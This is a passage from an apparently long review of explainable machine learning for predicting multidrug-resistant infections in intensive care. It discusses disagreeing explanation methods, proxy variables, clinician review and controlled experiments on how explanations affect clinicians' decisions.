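The July paper also compares three methods on the same data, and their results differ. For MDR patients, conditional mutual information highlighted how full the unit was, co-patients' treatments, and signs of intensive care such as tracheostomy, blood filtering and catheters. The attention weights and IT-SHAP both ranked earlier cultures highest, although not exactly the same ones. Some disagreement is to be expected because conditional mutual information describes the data without using a model.

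Escudero-Arnanz and colleagues judged the methods partly by how well they fitted clinical knowledge. They preferred attention, which they found the most detailed and the closest to that knowledge, and considered conditional mutual information the least reliable. Yet conditional mutual information was the method that highlighted invasive devices, which are among the best-known risk factors for resistance. A different clinician could have applied the same standard and preferred a different method. Once a group has chosen an explanation because it fits clinical knowledge, that fit can't also be evidence that the explanation is correct.

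This problem is common outside medicine. Krishna and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed data scientists, 84% of whom said that they ran into conflicting explanations in their daily work. The paper also proposes ways to measure the conflict. One of them, feature agreement, is the share of the top k features that two methods have in common:

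feature agreement = |top k of method A ∩ top k of method B| / k

For MDR patients in the July paper, the top three features by attention are earlier cultures of *Staphylococcus*, *Pseudomonas* and *Acinetobacter*. The top three by IT-SHAP include sulfonamides instead of *Acinetobacter*, so feature agreement is 2/3. A stricter measure also requires the shared features to have the same sign, but it cannot be calculated here because attention weights have no sign.

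Krishna and colleagues found that when explanations conflicted, practitioners often chose between them by rules of thumb, such as trusting a favourite method. Choosing the explanation that looks most medical is a similar rule of thumb, because it favours familiar explanations whether or not they describe the model.

*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) takes another approach, training models so that different explanation methods agree about them more often. This would spare users some confusion, but it wouldn't show that either of two agreeing methods describes the model correctly, because both can be wrong.

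### Sensible variables that stand for something else

A medically sensible variable can help a model predict resistance for a reason that has little to do with the one a clinician has in mind. It may be a proxy, meaning that it is correlated with something the model's data don't record directly.

*An explainable machine learning approach to predicting carbapenem resistance in Klebsiella pneumoniae* (Geng, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that uses 5,794 records from a hospital in Dalian, China, to predict whether a patient's *Klebsiella* resists carbapenems. The most important feature is admission to intensive care, because 33% of the bacteria from intensive care patients were resistant, compared with 5% of the rest. Geng and colleagues interpret this feature as a combined marker of severe illness, invasive procedures, antibiotic exposure and other things that the records don't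 capture.

They also tested the effect of losing such markers by removing every variable that measured a duration, such as days on carbapenems or days with a breathing tube. This cut the number of features from 56 to 36, but the ROC AUC of one of their models fell only from 97.7% to 94.3%. The remaining features evidently carried much of the same information. If a clinician objects to a proxy and has it removed, the model may therefore make almost the same predictions using other proxies.

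The high rank of antifungals in the 2022 Fuenlabrada analysis probably reflects severe illness or a long stay. The group didn't test this, but a later result is consistent with it. When Martínez-Agüero and colleagues added a severity score to the inputs in February 2024, antifungals were no longer among the drugs they singled out. But they also changed the windows, so the severity score may not be the reason.

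An antibiotic prescription can also reflect a doctor's suspicion of resistance. Suppose doctors suspect resistance in 200 of 1,000 patients and give all 200 a carbapenem. They are good judges, so 40% of these patients turn out to have MDR, compared with 10% of the other 800. Even if the drug has no effect on resistance, a model trained on these records would predict a 40% risk for patients on a carbapenem, and SHAP would correctly attribute the higher predicted risk to the drug. A clinician checking the explanation would find the carbapenem on the patient's chart and on any list of known risk factors.

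The prediction reflects only the doctors' own judgement, so a doctor who treats it as a second opinion counts the same evidence twice. In this example, 16% of all patients have MDR, and a doctor's suspicion multiplies the odds by 3.5, which raises the probability to 40%. Counting that suspicion again through the prediction multiplies the odds by another 3.5 and wrongly raises the probability to 70%.

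The example is invented, and nobody has measured how much of this effect the Fuenlabrada models contain. The effect is possible there because in 2022 and 2025 the windows included the day of the MDR culture, when a doctor may already have changed the treatment. Geng and colleagues count only drugs given before staff took the sample. This excludes treatment prompted by the laboratory's results, but not treatment prompted by an earlier suspicion.

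The best February 2024 network may use year of admission partly as a marker of the wider screening that began in June 2013, though this is again an inference. A clinician could easily accept the variable anyway, since resistance does change over time. The group could check the inference by plotting MDR cases by month. A screening effect should appear as a sudden rise in June 2013, mostly among cases found in the first two days of a stay. If resistance itself had spread, the rise would probably be more gradual and would include later cases.

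Yang and colleagues attribute the importance of tube feeding, their model's leading feature, mainly to severe illness, but they also note a problem with length of stay. Their model predicts whether MDR will appear at any time during the rest of the stay, and patients who stay longer have more samples taken. MDR patients stayed for an average of 10.3 days and the others for 3.9. A variable that predicts a long stay will therefore predict a positive culture, even if it has no connection with resistance.

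In a further test, Yang and colleagues kept only patients whose MDR status was clear within a fixed time. The ROC AUC fell from 78.4% to 74.1% with a 48-hour limit and to 72.2% with a 72-hour limit. The drop is consistent with the model partly predicting length of stay, although they say only that the changed definition of the outcome may be responsible.

A proxy is harmless if the hospital only wants to know which patients to watch. It becomes a problem when somebody acts on the variable itself, or when its relationship to what it stands for changes. If the unit began tube feeding everyone on the first day, tube feeding would no longer separate sick patients from the rest, but the explanations would look the same as before.

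### Sensible explanations of weak predictions

The 2022 Fuenlabrada paper reports that clinicians were "especially satisfied" with the new insights. The network used for the SHAP ranking had a ROC AUC of 65%, only modestly better than guessing.

A sensible explanation and a weak prediction can easily go together. Take a model that uses a single yes-or-no feature. Its ROC AUC depends only on how common the feature is in each group:

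AUC = ½ + ½ (share of MDR patients with the feature − share of other patients with it)

In Yang and colleagues' data, 87.8% of MDR patients were ventilated, compared with 77.3% of the others. A model that used only ventilation would have a ROC AUC of 55%, so it would be almost useless. Yet its explanation would always be that ventilation raised the risk, which is faithful to the model and agrees with the medical literature.

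Tube feeding is a less obvious predictor, but 42.1% of MDR patients received it, compared with 14.0% of the others. A model using only tube feeding would reach 64%, about the same as Xu and colleagues' model with five blood tests. A clinician choosing between the two single-feature models based on their explanations would probably choose the worse one.

Clinicians may have been right to value the 2022 results. A weak model can still pick up a real association, just as smoking causes lung cancer although most smokers never develop it. A ranking of features across thousands of patients may therefore be informative even when predictions for individual patients are poor. But a doctor who trusts the ranking may come to trust the individual predictions too, and a good ranking is not evidence that they are accurate.

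### Clinicians judging their own choices

In 2022, clinicians reviewed the 26 features chosen by the selection vote and accepted them as suitable for the models. The group then trained the network on those features, ranked them with SHAP, and reported that the top five agreed with clinicians' intuition. Five features drawn at random from the list would also have looked reasonable, because all 26 describe the drugs a patient took, ventilation, or the co-patients, and antibiotics, invasive devices and nearby carriers are all established risk factors.

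In a similar case in February 2024, Martínez-Agüero and colleagues chose eight admission variables based on the clinical knowledge of the hospital's intensive care team. One was the SAPS-3 severity score. The selection methods kept it, and the hospital's staff then judged this consistent with the clinical literature. The algorithms added some information by selecting the score over other variables on the list, but the staff's approval is unsurprising because they had proposed the score themselves.

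The value of approval depends on how often clinicians would also approve of a bad model. Suppose that a hospital gives a model a 50% chance of being sound, and that clinicians accept 95% of the explanations from sound models and 85% of those from unsound ones. These figures are invented. After the clinicians approve, the chance that the model is sound is

0.95 / (0.95 + 0.85) = 53%.

If clinicians accepted only 20% of the explanations from unsound models, the result would be 83%. The Fuenlabrada papers don't report showing clinicians an explanation from a model known to be wrong, so we can't estimate from them how often clinicians accept such explanations.

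The July 2024 study could more easily have produced an implausible ranking. Its 80 or so features included insulin and changes of position in bed, and a clinician might well have objected if either had ranked first. Neither did, which counts slightly in the model's favour. But the clinician who would have had to object also helped develop the paper's conclusions.

Clinicians are still useful in designing the model because they know which variables staff record reliably and which ones matter for care. A model built without them would probably be worse. The circularity affects only how much their later approval of the model can prove.

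### From association to isolation advice

The consequences are most serious when researchers treat an association in the model as a cause and recommend changes in care. Xu and colleagues suggest correcting anaemia in patients with low haematocrit to reduce their risk of MDR infection, but in their model a higher haematocrit raises the predicted risk. The contradiction may have gone unnoticed because the advice is medically familiar.

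In July 2024, Escudero-Arnanz and colleagues advised isolating patients with a non-resistant *Staphylococcus* or *Pseudomonas* and letting those with other non-resistant bacteria share space. They based this advice on which microbes they expected to become resistant.

The model's label records the first MDR culture of any kind, so the model has no information about whether a particular microbe becomes resistant. A patient with a non-resistant *Staphylococcus* on day 1 and an MDR *Pseudomonas* on day 9 is a positive case, even though the *Staphylococcus* never became resistant.

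Several different processes could produce the same association, and they call for different precautions:

| Why an early culture might precede MDR | What it would mean for isolation |
|---|---|
| The patient's own bacteria become resistant during treatment | Isolation could protect the other patients |
| The patient is frail and catches an MDR microbe from somebody else | Staff should keep carriers away from this patient |
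| Doctors take more samples from sicker patients and so find more | The culture itself gives no reason to isolate |
| The patient already carried an MDR microbe that the first sample missed | Staff should repeat the screening, and isolate the patient if it is positive |

A SHAP heatmap would look the same in all four cases. To tell them apart, the hospital would have to check whether the bacteria from the earlier and later cultures belonged to the same strain, ideally by comparing their genomes.

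A mistake in the advice about sharing space would expose other patients. In the July data, 15.6% of patients had an MDR culture. Even if an earlier culture of the "safe" kind halved that risk, about 8 in every 100 patients with such a culture would still have an MDR culture. But unnecessary isolation takes up single rooms and staff time that a known carrier may need.

Both recommendations could pass a plausibility check. Isolating patients to stop resistant bacteria from spreading is standard practice, and *Staphylococcus* and *Pseudomonas* are well-known threats in intensive care. The claim that these patients' own bacteria will change is doubtful, but it is easy to miss because other parts of the advice are familiar.

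Acting on the advice would also change the data. If isolation worked, later records would show fewer MDR cultures among patients who arrived with *Staphylococcus*. A model trained on those records might then rate these patients as low-risk, and a hospital that trusted it might stop isolating them.

### When clinical knowledge catches a fault

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana et al., 2015) describes an error of this kind that doctors found in a model for pneumonia. In the 1990s, researchers in a large project trained several models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, partly so that hospitals could treat low-risk patients at home. A neural network was the most accurate, but a program that learned readable rules from the same data produced a rule that patients with asthma had a lower risk of dying.

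The pattern was real because patients with asthma usually went straight to intensive care, where prompt treatment made them less likely to die than other pneumonia patients. A hospital that used the model to decide whom to send home would have denied these patients the treatment that kept them alive. The researchers decided not to use the neural network on patients because it had probably learned the same pattern, and they had no way to find out what other mistakes it contained.

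Caruana and colleagues later trained a readable model on 14,199 pneumonia patients. It adds up separate effects:

log odds of death = constant + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fⱼₖ(xⱼ, xₖ)

Each function fⱼ is a curve showing how risk changes with one variable, and each fⱼₖ shows how two variables act together. A doctor can look at every curve and correct any that seem dangerous. The model had a ROC AUC of 85.8%, slightly higher than a random forest's 84.6%. It also contained the asthma effect, and it predicted a lower risk for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, probably for similar reasons.

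This example is the strongest argument for asking clinicians to review a model. They caught a fault that no accuracy score on the hospital's own data would have revealed, because the asthma pattern made the predictions more accurate. They could catch it because they saw the model's actual parts, so the explanation was certain to be faithful, and because the effect contradicted something every doctor knows.

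Clinical review is good at finding misleading patterns that surprise doctors, but poor at finding those that match what they already believe. The apparent protective effect of first-generation cephalosporins in the 2022 Fuenlabrada network may, like the asthma effect, reflect how doctors treat patients. But Martínez-Agüero and colleagues already believed in this effect, so they presented the result as a success.

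Marzyeh Ghassemi, Luke Oakden-Rayner and Andrew Beam argued in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care* (2021) that current methods can describe in general terms how a system works, but are unreliable for explaining individual decisions. A heatmap on a chest X-ray, for example, may show which area influenced the model's output without showing which feature in that area mattered. Doctors have to infer the feature themselves, and tend to assume it is the one they would have used. Ghassemi and her colleagues recommended that hospitals rely on thorough validation instead of asking doctors to judge each explanation.

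Other researchers defended explanation. Sandeep Reddy replied in the same journal in 2022 that medicine should not give up on it. Julia Amann and colleagues, in *To explain or not to explain?* (2022), examined a system that listens to emergency calls and alerts the dispatcher to a possible cardiac arrest. They concluded that the value of an explanation depends partly on how well the system has been validated, who uses it and what part it plays in the decision. A list of features might be very useful to a team reviewing the system's mistakes, but it is of little use to a dispatcher with seconds to act.

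The two sides disagree less than the titles of their papers suggest. Ghassemi and her co-authors accept that explanations can help developers find faults in a model. The asthma case supports that use, because experts studied the whole model before any patient's care depended on it. It gives much less support to the idea that a doctor on a ward round can use one patient's SHAP plot to decide whether to believe the prediction.

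### True findings that look wrong

Rejecting every result that conflicts with clinical knowledge would also discard useful predictors. Tube feeding was the most influential feature in Yang and colleagues' model, but it is an odd predictor of resistance, and a cautious clinician might have asked them to remove it. If staff use the forecast only to decide which patients to watch, it doesn't matter that feeding isn't the cause.

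Clinical expectations can also be too general. For example, a reviewer who insisted that nearby carriers raise the risk for every organism might reject a model that had correctly learned that they do not for vancomycin-resistant enterococci.

The philosopher Alex John London argued in 2019 that medicine has often accepted treatments before anyone could explain them. Doctors used aspirin for decades without knowing how it relieved pain, and they still don't fully understand why lithium steadies mood, but they trusted both drugs because patients got better. London concluded that accuracy demonstrated on patients should count for more than an explanation of how a model works. His argument is weaker for the models in this field, which mostly lack such evidence. The evidence for a well-established drug includes trials comparing it with an alternative, while most of these models have only been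 tested on old records.

Yang and colleagues were careful with a surprising result: taking statins, which are cholesterol drugs, lowered the predicted risk of MDR. About 25% of MDR patients took statins, compared with 36% of the others. Laboratory work suggests that statins reduce inflammation and may help some antibiotics work, which could explain the result. Yang and colleagues describe this research but also cite reviews that question it. They conclude that the association may partly reflect other differences between the patients, and they do not recommend statins.

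Clinicians usually ask about sample size, missing variables and how doctors chose the treatment when the direction of an association surprises them, but rarely when they expected it. Yet ventilation and MDR co-patients could be proxies just as easily as statins could, and the only way to find out is to ask the same questions about them.

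## Experiments on clinicians who are shown explanations

Controlled experiments can test whether explanations lead clinicians to better decisions, which the informal consultations at Fuenlabrada can't. Researchers give some clinicians a model's advice alone and others the same advice with an explanation, then compare their decisions. The results so far are mostly discouraging, because explanations often make people think better of the advice but seldom help them notice when it is wrong. No experiment of this kind appears to have been published on resistance predictions, so the evidence comes from experiments on X-rays, skin photographs, written cases and the treatment of sepsis.

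### Trust, agreement, correct decisions and caught errors

These experiments measure four outcomes. Stated trust is what clinicians report in a questionnaire, such as how useful they found the advice. Agreement is how closely their decisions match the advice. Correct decisions are those that match the true answer, where researchers know it. Error detection is the share of wrong advice that clinicians reject.

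A good result on one outcome can accompany a bad result on another. Suppose three doctors each receive 100 MDR alarms, of which 41 are true, as with the best Fuenlabrada network. A decision is correct if the doctor follows a true alarm or rejects a false one.

| Doctor | Agreement | Correct decisions | False alarms rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows every alarm | 100% | 41% | 0% |
| Rejects 45 false alarms and 15 true ones | 40% | 71% | 76% |
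| Rejects every alarm | 0% | 59% | 100% |

If all the advice in an experiment is wrong, the doctor who agrees with it most often makes the fewest correct decisions, and a doctor who rejects all of it catches every error without any skill. Researchers therefore have to include both right and wrong advice and report the results for each.

Many studies measure only whether clinicians trust the system and agree with it. In *Guiding Antibiotic Therapy with Machine Learning*, 65 specialists read cases of bloodstream infection along with antibiotic recommendations from an AI system. They reported that the system made decisions easier in 97.8% of cases, and their choices matched its recommendations in 87.8%. Neither figure measures whether the antibiotics were right, and a mistake shared by the specialist and the system counts as agreement.

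*Reporting radiographers' interaction with Artificial Intelligence* found no significant correlation between how much radiographers trusted an AI system and how often they changed their decisions after seeing its feedback. However, they changed their decisions so rarely that a correlation would have been hard to detect.

### Hospital clinicians and biased advice

In 2023, Sarah Jabbour and her colleagues published one of the largest experiments on practising clinicians. It concerned acute respiratory failure, whose cause can be hard to determine, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. The 457 participants were hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states. For each written case, they saw the patient's symptoms, examination findings, laboratory results and chest X-ray, and judged how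 likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause.

All participants judged two cases without AI, which gave a baseline accuracy of 73.0%. They then judged six with AI advice, three with a standard model and three with a model that the researchers had deliberately biased. About half the participants also saw an explanation based on the X-ray image. The table gives the change from the baseline in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals.

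| Advice | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 (0.5 to 5.2) | +4.4 (2.0 to 6.9) |
| Biased model | −11.3 (−15.5 to −7.2) | −9.1 (−13.2 to −4.9) |

With the biased model, the explanation improved accuracy by 2.3 points, but the interval ran from −2.7 to 7.2, so it may have had no effect. Even an improvement of 7.2 points would have left clinicians about four points less accurate than they were without AI.

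A smaller experiment on brain scans suggests that explanations may also add little when advice is generally good. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, reports that 35 neurosurgeons were 82.5% accurate alone, 87.7% with an AI prediction, and 88.5% when they also saw which parts of the scan had influenced the prediction. The last increase was not statistically significant. The review rated only eight of its studies (16%) as at low risk of bias.

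### Explanations that make all advice more persuasive

Khanna, Wang and colleagues tested 257 medical students at a Chinese teaching hospital in *AI Transparency Paradox*. Each student estimated the probabilities of different diagnoses for 15 real cases, before and after receiving advice from GPT-4, an older language model that was right 73.4% of the time. The researchers paid the students according to their accuracy. Adding an explanation to the advice raised accuracy by 4.3 percentage points when the advice was right and lowered it by 4.6 points when it was wrong.

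Khanna and colleagues calculated from the size of the students' revisions how accurate the students must have believed the explained advice to be. They got 88% for right advice and 79% for wrong advice. The difference suggests that the students had some sense of when to doubt the system, but they gave even its wrong advice more weight than its record justified. Explained advice had the largest effect on students who were unsure of the diagnosis beforehand, improving their accuracy by 13.8 points when it was right and reducing it by 14.4 when it was wrong.

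The paper gives the overall benefit of explanations as 3.2 points. This figure appears to count only the gain from right advice, since 0.734 × 4.3 = 3.2. Subtracting the loss from wrong advice, 0.266 × 4.6 = 1.2, leaves about 1.9 points.

*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compared four kinds of AI advice on skin photographs. One group saw only a prediction and the model's confidence in it. Others also saw a heatmap, a set of similar images, or an explanation written by a language model. The 623 members of the public in the study had to tell melanoma from harmless moles. A correct prediction raised their accuracy by 8.6 points on its own and by 13.4 points with a written explanation. A wrong prediction lowered their accuracy by 14.6 points on its own and by 21.1 points with a written explanation.

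Whether such an explanation does more good than harm depends on how often the advice is right. If it adds g points when the advice is right and costs l points when it is wrong, it improves accuracy overall only if the share of right advice, p, satisfies

p · g > (1 − p) · l, or p > l / (g + l).

| Experiment | Effect of the explanation on good advice | Effect on bad advice | Advice must be right more than |
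|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan, 457 clinicians | +1.5 | +2.3, not significant | No minimum |
| Khanna and colleagues, 257 medical students | +4.3 | −4.6 | 52% of the time |
| Xu and colleagues, 623 lay people, written explanations | +4.8 | −6.5 | 58% of the time |

Doctors did better than the public in the skin study. Xu and colleagues gave 153 primary care physicians the harder task of naming the disease without a list of options. Without AI, their first answer was right only 11.5% of the time, and AI advice raised this by 21.5 percentage points. The prediction alone helped them most. Xu and colleagues also report that the doctors benefited from written explanations whether or not the AI was right, and MIT's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* says that wrong advice did not mislead them.

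That resilience is encouraging, but the task may have exaggerated it, because doctors who are wrong nearly nine times out of ten without help have little accuracy to lose. The researchers also split the 153 doctors among eight versions of the experiment, about 19 in each, so the comparisons between explanations are imprecise.

### Sepsis treatment in intensive care

The experiments closest to the setting of MDR models concern doses of fluids and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure) for patients with sepsis. In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2023) asked 86 intensive care doctors to choose doses for 16 patients each. Each doctor saw no advice for some patients, and for others saw the doses other doctors had chosen, an AI recommendation, or an AI recommendation with a list of the most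 important features.

In one experiment, AI advice without an explanation shifted the fluid dose doctors chose by an average of 90 ml an hour compared with no advice, and advice with an explanation shifted it by 85 ml an hour. The shift in the vasopressor dose was the same for both. The explanations had no visible effect on how far doctors followed the system. Doctors rated them at only about 2 out of 5 for usefulness, and those who rated them higher did not follow explained advice more closely. Nobody knows the best dose for such patients, so the experiment could not measure whether the doctors' decisions were correct.

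In *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (2023), Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues studied the decision process by asking 24 intensive care clinicians to think aloud while treating four patients from hospital records. The researchers chose AI advice that differed from what most clinicians had done for similar patients. Each participant treated one patient without AI, one with a written recommendation, one with a written recommendation and a SHAP chart, and one with a chart of alternative treatments.

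Compared with the written recommendation alone, the SHAP chart raised ratings of the AI's usefulness by 0.83 points on a seven-point scale and ratings of how much the AI added to clinicians' confidence by 1.08 points. But participants who saw the AI's advice chose the same treatment as the AI about 42% of the time, whether or not they also saw an explanation. Before seeing the advice, they had matched it 33% of the time, a difference of about two decisions in 24. The higher ratings may partly reflect growing familiarity, because everyone saw the explanations after the plain advice.

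In the recordings, seven clinicians ignored the advice throughout. Twelve negotiated, for example by accepting the fluids but postponing the vasopressor. Three accepted each recommendation completely or dismissed it, and two always accepted at least part of it. The advice had no detectable influence on 45 of the 72 decisions made with AI. In many of the others, clinicians accepted part of the advice, which a simple count of agreement would miss.

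*Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025) tested whether doctors can recognise dangerous advice, which neither of the previous two studies shows. It put 38 doctors in a simulated ward with a mannequin, a monitor and a researcher playing the nurse. The researchers invented all the recommendations. Each doctor saw six, two of which were unsafe, with extreme under- or overdoses. Doctors said they would stop 83% of the unsafe recommendations and 29% of the safe ones. The paper's headline figure of 92% for unsafe advice also counts doctors who asked for a senior opinion.

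The doctors detected errors well, but all of them saw explanations, so the experiment can't show that the explanations helped. Eye-tracking data from 19 of the doctors give reason to doubt that they did. Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2024), in *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI*, counted how often a doctor's gaze rested on each part of the room. Doctors looked at the AI screen more when its advice was unsafe, with an average of 962 gaze fixations compared with 704 when it was safe. Almost all the increase went to the recommendation. The average for each type of explanation rose only from 75 to 94, and the study was too small to tell whether that rise was real.

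The doctors also did not look back at the patient's chart or monitor more often after unsafe advice. They had already examined the patient and chosen a dose, so they could probably recognise an extreme recommendation by comparing it with their own choice.

### Antibiotic choice and resistance

The most closely related experiment on antibiotics is about when to switch patients from a drip to tablets. In *The impact of artificial intelligence-driven decision support on uncertain antimicrobial prescribing*, Bolton, Wilson and colleagues (2025) asked 42 clinicians from 23 British hospitals whether the patient in each of 12 written cases could switch. The clinicians had either the usual information alone or the usual information plus AI advice, with explanations on optional pages.

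Most decisions were similar with and without the AI. CAMO-Net's *How AI decision support influences antibiotic prescribing* (2025), a summary by the research network behind the study, reports that clinicians could identify and ignore wrong recommendations. Their decisions did shift when the system advised against switching, the cautious choice. According to *AI support shifts antibiotic switching decisions*, half the participants denied that the AI had changed their decisions, although overall it made switching less likely.

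Participants opened the explanations 9% of the time. If AI advice was available for half of the 504 decisions, they opened about 23 explanations. Just over half of the 42 participants opened at least one, so most of those who did apparently opened only one. The experiment compared usual care with AI advice and explanations combined, and participants opened so few explanations that it provides almost no evidence about whether reading one improved a decision.

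One randomised trial, reported by Lin, Chung and colleagues (2025) in *Implementing an AI-enhanced clinical decision support system for Stenotrophomonas maltophilia*, tested resistance predictions on 1,600 infections treated by 400 healthcare professionals in Taiwan. Half the infections were treated with standard care. For the other half, a model used the bacterium's mass spectrum to predict resistance a day before the laboratory result. Within 14 days, 11.5% of patients died in the AI group and 15.1% in the standard group (p = 0.03).

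The mortality result suggests that earlier information about resistance may save lives. It provides no evidence about the effect of explanations, because no group in the trial received predictions without them. The trial's registration, ISRCTN's *Testing a new AI tool to improve antibiotic prescriptions* (2024), lists doctors' confidence in their prescriptions as the main outcome and does not include deaths among the outcomes. The mortality result is therefore less certain than if the researchers had planned to test it from the start.

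A wider search by Hueda-Zavaleta, Flores-Palacios and colleagues (2026), reported in *AI-based clinical decision support systems for antibiotic therapy in common adult infections*, also found little. They screened 807 records, and ten studies met their criteria. They looked for comparisons with usual care, with doctors' own decisions, or with the period before a system was introduced. Such comparisons can show whether a system is useful, but they can't show whether its explanations are useful.

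### Why explanations seldom reveal errors

Time pressure is a possible reason, but the evidence for it is indirect. In the antibiotic study, participants who opened an explanation spent about a quarter of their time on the case reading it. The average case took two and a half minutes, so a doctor with many patients would spend more than half a minute on each explanation. But doctors in the simulated ward had no time limit, and they still did not clearly pay extra attention to the explanations when the advice was unsafe. A proper test would give some clinicians less time than others, and no experiment described here did that.

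There is stronger evidence for reassurance, in that some people seem to treat having an explanation as a sign of quality, whatever it contains. The students trusted explained advice too much, even when it was wrong. In the skin study, members of the public were especially willing to accept written explanations over other kinds when dermatologists had rated the explanations as poor. Nagendran and colleagues also cite a non-medical experiment in which both good and bad explanations made people follow advice more. *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?* uses the term "white box paradox" for trusting wrong advice because it comes with a persuasive explanation.

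Reassurance can't explain every result. The 86 intensive care doctors followed AI advice no more with an explanation than without one. Nagendran and colleagues suggest that the recommendation alone may have persuaded everyone who was open to persuasion, or that the explanations were too basic. Some doctors commented that the listed features made no physiological sense. The doctors may also have barely read the explanations, since they took only about four seconds longer per patient than with plain AI advice, a difference that was not significant.

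The explanation may also lack the information a clinician needs to spot the error. In the study by Sivaraman and colleagues, the AI sorted patients into 750 groups and recommended a treatment for each group. The SHAP chart showed which features placed the patient in a group by explaining a separate model trained to imitate the sorting. It didn't show why the AI preferred one treatment for that group. One clinician asked why low blood urea nitrogen should lead to fluids rather than vasopressors, found no answer in the chart, and rejected the advice. The chart gave the clinician no way to check whether that decision was sensible.

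A written explanation can hide an error by making it more convincing. Xu and colleagues describe a harmless but unusual mole that the AI classified as melanoma. When asked to explain this prediction, the language model cited the mole's uneven shape, a recognised sign of melanoma. Everything it mentioned was partly visible in the photograph, so a lay person who checked the explanation against the image would have become more confident in the wrong answer.

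The format of an explanation matters too. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues compared several formats in an experiment with 2,020 assessments by radiologists, described in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*. *LLM reasoning format shapes radiology accuracy* reports that step-by-step reasoning gave the best results, while a list of possible diagnoses made radiologists more likely to follow wrong suggestions. Radiologists may have accepted the lists more easily because such lists are familiar in medical practice. Step-by-step reasoning at least gives the reader separate steps to check.

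Clinicians may not ask for the explanations that would help them most. Several clinicians interviewed for *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts* wanted explanations that matched how they already thought about a patient. One senior doctor preferred a method because it fitted "my ground truth". An explanation chosen on that basis is less likely to reveal a mistake that the doctor and the model share.

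### What carries over to MDR alerts

Clinicians' stated trust is a poor substitute for measurements of their behaviour. Experiments on dose recommendations and antibiotic decisions showed this, as did eye tracking, and it is the finding that carries over best to resistance prediction. A hospital should therefore give little weight to a survey in which its staff say that an MDR model's explanations are useful.

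The dermatologists' and radiologists' tasks are probably easier than MDR prediction, because a doctor can form an independent opinion of a mole or an X-ray from the same image the model used. For a resistant microbe, there is nothing comparable to look at before the culture grows. The 83% detection rate in the simulated ward is also probably too optimistic for MDR alerts, because a dangerous overdose looks wrong immediately, whereas a false MDR alarm can look exactly like a true one.

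MDR alarms are also wrong more often than the advice in most of these experiments. The best Fuenlabrada network classifies about 74% of stays correctly, almost the same as the language model that advised the medical students. But most of its correct answers are for patients without an alarm, and only 41% of its alarms are correct. If a hospital showed explanations only with alarms, and they affected doctors as they affected the students, the result would be

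0.41 × 4.3 − 0.59 × 4.6 = −1.0,

or about one fewer correct decision per 100 alarms. This is only an illustration, since experienced intensive care doctors may be less easily persuaded than students, and needlessly isolating a patient is not as serious as missing a carrier. But it shows why a model's overall accuracy is the wrong figure for deciding whether to explain its alarms. Khanna and colleagues propose giving explanations only when a model is confident enough. For an MDR model, this would first require outputs that correspond to real risks.

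In the antibiotic study, clinicians were most easily influenced towards caution. The cautious response to an MDR alarm is usually to isolate the patient or choose a broader drug, so clinicians might accept false alarms more readily than false reassurance. This is a guess, because the study concerned switching to tablets, which carries different risks from withholding a broad antibiotic.

Unlike the sepsis experiments, an MDR experiment could measure whether doctors' decisions were correct, because a hospital usually knows what its cultures grew. Researchers could give intensive care doctors real past cases, with right and wrong predictions in the proportions the model produces, and randomly show them either the risk alone or the risk with a SHAP chart. They should ask for each doctor's own estimate first, because doctors and lay people in the skin study did worse with wrong advice when they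 saw it before forming an opinion.

A third group could receive deliberately false explanations. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* describes a simple way to make them by shuffling the credits among the features while leaving the recommendation unchanged. If doctors made the same decisions with the shuffled chart as with the real one, the chart's content could not have been guiding them.

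## Tests that do not depend on clinical judgement, and what regulators ask

Shuffling the credits in an explanation tests the doctor who reads it, but researchers can also test the model itself by changing its data, labels or patients and measuring how its predictions and explanations change. These tests don't require anyone to judge whether a risk factor sounds reasonable, so they can find faults that a clinical reviewer would accept. *ARMD-Predict*, which predicts whether particular antibiotics will work, is a useful example because its researchers ran several such tests and describe where their checks fell short. Its data come from Stanford, East Carolina University, UT Southwestern in Dallas and Mass General Brigham in Boston.

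### Cutting every window by the same rule

The Fuenlabrada group could test whether the windows reveal the outcome by fixing a prediction time, such as 8 a.m. on the fourth day of the stay. For every patient still in the unit without an MDR culture, the model would use the data recorded up to that moment to predict whether a first MDR culture will follow within seven days. All the windows would then start and end at the same points in the stay. If the ROC AUC fell from 81% to, say, 65%, much of the original score probably came from the old windows. A drug that had a high SHAP value in the original model but not in the new one was probably indicating a late stage of the stay.

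An easier check is to train a model on the padding alone. The researchers would replace each patient's grid, including all treatments, with a single row that marks which days are empty. A high score would mean that the position of the padding zeros identifies MDR patients.

*ARMD-Predict* had a related fault, which its researchers found and corrected. Their data give the time since an earlier antibiotic in whole days, so if a drug and a culture share a date, there is no way to tell which came first. The software kept the first drug record on each list, and the lists put same-day records at the top, so at Stanford every record it kept was from the day of the culture. Once they excluded same-day records, the median time since the last antibiotic rose from 0 to 70 days. An explanation of the faulty model might well have ranked recent antibiotic use among the top predictors, and few clinicians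 would have objected.

The correction covers patients' histories but not their laboratory results, some of which may be from after the doctor ordered the culture. The public version of the tool therefore uses a shorter list of variables that are meant to be available when the doctor orders the culture.

### Training on earlier patients and testing on later ones

A random split mixes patients from all years, so it doesn't test how the model performs after a change in practice. In 21 comparisons in *ARMD-Predict*, splitting the data by date instead of at random lowered the ROC AUC by an average of four percentage points.

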